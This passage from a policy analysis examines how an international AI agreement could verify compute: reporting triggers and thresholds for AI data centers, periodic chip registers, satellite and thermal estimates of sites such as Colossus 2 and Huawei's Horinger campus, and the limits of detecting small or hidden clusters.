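An agreement could require reports of events that leave dated records inside the company. Electrical and computer logs would show when the first AI chip in a building received power. A signed lease or construction contract would show when the company had committed itself, even if its managers had decided informally weeks before. A determined forger could still falsify these records, but inspectors could ask for them.

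A building's purpose is harder to determine. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed six buildings from its estimate for Prometheus after an industry expert said the site's five production data centers did not hold the retrofitted H100s and that the first tent was not for AI. The projected total fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Under a rule limited to "AI data centers", Meta might have had no duty to report those buildings, and could have installed AI chips in them later. Chip deliveries are a better trigger here because they don't depend on what the owner says the building is for.

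### Thresholds

Any reporting threshold gives owners a reason to stay just below it. A 25-megawatt limit on total power would have allowed about 14,000 H100s at the efficiency of Colossus 1. The same power supports about 23,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 today, and would support about 44,000 at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. A fixed megawatt threshold therefore allows unreported clusters to have more computing power each year, even if nobody tries to evade it.

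An owner could also divide a campus into several legal facilities, or open a small hall and enlarge it later. Eight 24-megawatt facilities would have been enough for Colossus 1 in September 2024. The agreement should therefore count planned final capacity and add up the capacity of neighboring buildings that serve the same owner or user.

Reporting rules for expansions need a running total, because owners who had to report only single additions of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more could add 90,000 every month without filing a report. Measuring each addition from the last reported figure would solve this, because the second 90,000 would bring the total change to 180,000 and trigger a report.

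The draft treaty avoids most of these problems by setting a very low limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters. It forbids owners to move smaller groups of chips between sites to escape monitoring, and calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. It does not require registration of every loose chip, partly because Scher and colleagues expect few to remain once states have declared their clusters. Building a cluster of 100,000 H100s from unmonitored groups would take 6,250 groups of 16, which is hardly practical, but somebody could build a cluster of a few hundred this way.

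### How many notices would there be?

Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centers. Suppose each sends five notices over three years, for the site, construction, power, first chips and first operation. The four sites examined here also increased their capacity an average of three times after opening, nearly always within about a year. If every site grew that often and reported each increase, the 99 sites would send about 460 notices a year.

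The real number would be higher because the database covered only 26 to 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity during 2026. If the missing sites were similar in size, the total would be between 1,000 and 1,800 notices a year. The missing sites are probably smaller, so there would be more of them, but many would grow too slowly to send three expansion notices a year. An agency that can handle quarterly returns from the same sites should be able to handle that many notices.

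Taken literally, the draft treaty's rule on chip transfers would cover even a single replacement chip. If sales continue at the rate used earlier for the world total, the world will add about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or nearly 180,000 racks of 72 GB200 chips. Many chips also move more than once, for example from the factory to a server maker and then to the data center.

Owners could cover several deliveries in one notice. From June to August 2026, Oracle delivered about 1,400 chips (20 racks) a day to Abilene. A notice every two weeks could list the next 20,000 chips by type and serial number. If all 99 sites filed on that schedule, they would send about 2,600 notices a year. The approvals would be harder to manage than the paperwork, since a dispute over one notice could hold up two weeks of deliveries.

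### When no notice arrives

If an inspectorate receives no notice about a site for six months, the owner may have built nothing, forgotten to report or hidden an expansion. With event-triggered reports alone, the inspectorate cannot distinguish these cases or find sites it doesn't already know about.

A periodic register requires the owner to report even when nothing has happened. It also allows a simple check, because the last register plus reported additions minus reported removals should equal the new register. The IAEA does something similar with nuclear material. Krawec describes how the agency combines a facility's itemized inventory with inspection data to look for losses or diversion.

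At Colossus 2, a register for 31 March 2026 would have listed 278,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Notices in April and June would have added 278,000 and 556,000. If the June notice had been missing, the March register and April notice would have added up to 556,000, while an accurate register for the end of June would have listed 1,112,000. Inspectors would have seen the difference when that register arrived, and they could have used serial numbers to identify the chips not covered by a notice.

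An owner who hid the expansion would also have to falsify the register. That would make a later claim to have forgotten much less believable and give inspectors a specific number to check by counting chips.

The chemical treaty shows how to deal with less serious cases. According to the OPCW, if inspectors find Schedule 1 activity that should have been in the last annual declaration, they record it as an issue requiring further attention, which stays open until the state corrects its declaration. When the new chemicals were added to the list in 2020, inspectors who found work with them before that year's declaration was due were to note it without legal consequences. An AI agreement could likewise treat a single missing notice as an error to correct by the next register. A chip still missing from both the notices and the register after that date would be a violation.

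## What satellites, permits and power records show without a declaration

Nobody had to declare Colossus 2, but its growth is public because Musk posted about it, SpaceX described it in a prospectus, and outsiders counted its chillers in satellite images. By 12 August 2026, Epoch AI's page on the site listed its capacity as 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. A quarterly declaration with that figure would have arrived 17 days later, and the latest annual declaration would still have listed 278,000. If outsiders can track construction this well, a late declaration need not leave anyone ignorant of a site's capacity, which is the strongest objection to judging reporting schedules by the capacity they miss.

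The outside estimate is still closer to the site's actual capacity than the annual declaration after allowing for error. Even if Epoch AI's October estimate for Colossus 2 was too high by a factor of 1.3, its usual margin of error for record-holding sites, the site had 1.13 million H100-equivalents, four times the figure in the annual declaration. An honest declaration is exact on its reference date, but at the record growth rate the site exceeds the declared figure by a factor of 1.3 after about two and a half months. An annual declaration filed 90 days after its reference date would therefore already be off by more than Epoch AI's usual margin.

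However, the American sites are easy to study from outside because they are enormous, local governments publish permits for them, and their owners discuss them publicly. SpaceX supplied the chip counts for Colossus 2, which an owner with something to hide would not have done. A list of the fastest known buildouts also leaves out any that nobody noticed. Even in the United States, there is no public queue of planned projects, and developers often work through obscure holding companies, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Meta, for example, has used a company called Wildcat LLC.

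### From cleared land to a number of chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database, and only then turns to satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for cleared land and found large buildings whose design they recognized from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for part of Prometheus. To tell a data center from a warehouse, they look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation.

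The next step is to date the construction. Free, low-resolution satellite images, available about every three days, show land clearing and new roofs when clouds don't block the view. Images sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit are available only sporadically. Satellites can't see the fit-out indoors, so Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

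Epoch AI then estimates power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it worked out how capacity depends on features such as the number and diameter of the fans. The calculation is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit.

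Dividing IT power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a building holds, so it infers the type from what the owner had acquired about three months earlier. Chip type greatly affects the estimate of computing capacity. 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 118,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio for Colossus 2, but about 48,000 at the ratio for Huawei's Horinger site in China.

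### How far off the estimates can be

The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In cases where it had a different reference value, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But Epoch AI tuned the model on this reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

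Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Combining sources reduces these errors. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, whose estimates of each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. Air permits for backup generators are often useful, but at the largest AI sites the generators increasingly cover only part of the load.

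Company announcements also need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025, its developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from April and May show workers still laying foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The count of 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, 20 more than the county's permit allowed in July 2025, also came from aerial photographs.

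Infrared images can show whether a finished building is running, as at Prometheus. At a 50-megawatt building in Vineland with a reported start-up date of October 2025, a drone survey found that the cooling units covering the roof were all cold. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a post by a company that sells such surveys, concludes that the building had no power yet. Infrared satellites could also make this check. One launched in March 2026 has a resolution of 3.5 meters, which is probably enough to pick out a hot building.

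A government could easily afford the satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At an assumed $2,000 each, monthly images of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $2.4 million a year.

### What the public database leaves out

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 44 percent in September, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. If the world's capacity has kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the database leaves out about 21 million H100-equivalents, or between 8 and 27 million given that interval.

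Most of this capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI focuses on large sites, mainly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together add significant capacity.

Chip sales are easier to trace than chip locations. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its records to the company that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though the missing chips seem unlikely to all be in one place.

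### How small a site can outsiders find?

Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and those below 100 to be difficult. They call the difficulty of finding clusters of 1,000 "unclear". They write that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use. The table combines their plan for locating clusters, which reflects these differences, with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what each size looks like.

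| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Planned date for locating such clusters | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Day 100 | 117 days |

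The experience of Epoch AI and others supports the claim about 100,000. The evidence for 10,000 is much weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

A limit near 10 megawatts makes physical sense because cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have one. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks unusual. A 1-megawatt site has no feature as unusual. As chips improve, more computing capacity will fit below the limit.

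Finding a data center in a whole country is harder than recognizing one in an image. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers from scratch, since the buildings may look too generic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. When Epoch AI's researchers searched in Mississippi, they already knew which county to search. An intelligence agency with a tip about the location could probably find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but there is little evidence that it could find every site of that size.

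Electricity records help narrow the search because chips draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Utility records also don't include electricity that a site generates for itself, as Colossus 2 does.

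A missed site matters more when an agreement sets a low compute limit. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed in 12 days. If the limit were 10²⁶, even 10,000 H100s would need about four months to exceed it. Outside observation could therefore do much more to enforce a high limit than a low one.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think observers can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be hard to conceal.

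### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how well these methods work in a country that publishes less. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei has 81,000 H100-equivalents operating there, about 5 percent of Colossus 2's latest capacity. But Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-center regions and found only two sites likely to match or exceed Horinger. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

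| Date | Buildings in operation | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 8 October 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Land clearing after an official ceremony |
| 11 June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 | Finished exterior, moving fans |
| 12 May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 | Moving fans, parked cars |
| 18 August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 | Finished exterior, moving fans |
| 22 December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 | Local government notice of completion, plus three months |

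The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its buildings have far fewer cooling towers, too few for large numbers of AI chips. In the other zones, they looked for signs that the equipment was running. Moving fans leave colored "ghosts" in some satellite images, and in one image water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower.

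Each further step added uncertainty. The cooling equipment on the four AI buildings suggests 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI reduces this to 216 megawatts because about 76 percent of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use, though Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier than that average. No image shows the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's estimated sales that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

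Even so, the images would have been more informative than an annual declaration. A declaration for 31 December 2025 would probably have listed one building with 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August, even the low end of Cottier and Bye's range was almost twice that.

The images would be much less useful for checking an up-to-date declaration. An August declaration by Huawei of either 60,000 or 120,000 H100-equivalents would fit the estimate. Images could reveal that Huawei had left a building at Horinger out of its declaration, but not that it had left out half of the chips.

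Observations of Horinger are also infrequent. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images by August 2026, and its timeline has no entry for the 267 days between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. That gap is more than twice the 122 days xAI took to convert the Memphis factory.

Ownership can be harder to establish than size. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. National totals are even less certain. Published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). That paper maps more than 1,000 facilities and arrives at a total of over 24 gigawatts for data centers of all kinds. Much of the evidence exists, but most of the primary sources are in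 Chinese.

### Changes that images miss

An owner who replaces old chips with better ones may change little that is visible in satellite images. At Google Omaha, for example, an analyst who counted cooling units and assumed the same chips as before would miss most of the growth that Epoch AI projects. Sales records might show that Google had new chips, but not which building they went to.

Capacity spread over many ordinary sites can also go unnoticed, even when nobody is hiding it, because each site may be too small or plain to attract attention. The Horinger area alone has 62 computing centers, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, while Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei covers three buildings. Running one large training job across distant sites is harder than running it in one place, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that training methods are beginning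 to need less bandwidth between chips.

A satellite image also does not show what the chips are doing, because a data hall looks the same from above whether its owner is training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

### Giving inspectors something to check

To find chips that satellite images miss, Scher and colleagues would start with sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. They rate these records as very useful for checking another country's clusters of any size down to 16 H100s, but do not rely on satellites for clusters of 100 or fewer. International inspectors could check a sample of the records instead of reading them all. Smuggling is the main gap, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already entered China illegally.

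Sales records are much more useful when there are declarations to compare them with. Suppose they show that companies in one country received 300,000 chips, but the country's declared sites hold only 220,000. Inspectors can then ask where the other 80,000 are. Without the declarations, they would have to find and count all 300,000 themselves.

Inspections can establish what a building is. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, visiting aluminum smelters to check that nobody has turned one into a data center, which would be immediately clear from the inside. Baker and colleagues propose checking a data center's design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, so that a declared site cannot contain hidden rooms with more chips. They would also look for undeclared sites using documents from suppliers of specialized data-center components other than chips.

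People who worked on a hidden site may be the best source, because even a carefully compartmentalized secret project needs technicians, builders and suppliers. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size, but only somewhat useful for a government looking for clusters at home. Their draft treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The ratings are judgments, and nobody can count on a whistleblower coming forward before a training run ends.

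Images are most useful between declarations, when they can prompt a question. Under the draft treaty, a state must acknowledge a formal query within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Suppose analysts had spent two weeks studying the 15 June 2026 image of Colossus 2 and had then asked why the site had so much new cooling equipment. The answer would have been due by 4 July, eight weeks before a quarterly declaration. The answer would have given inspectors a chip count to check on site, which the image alone could not provide.
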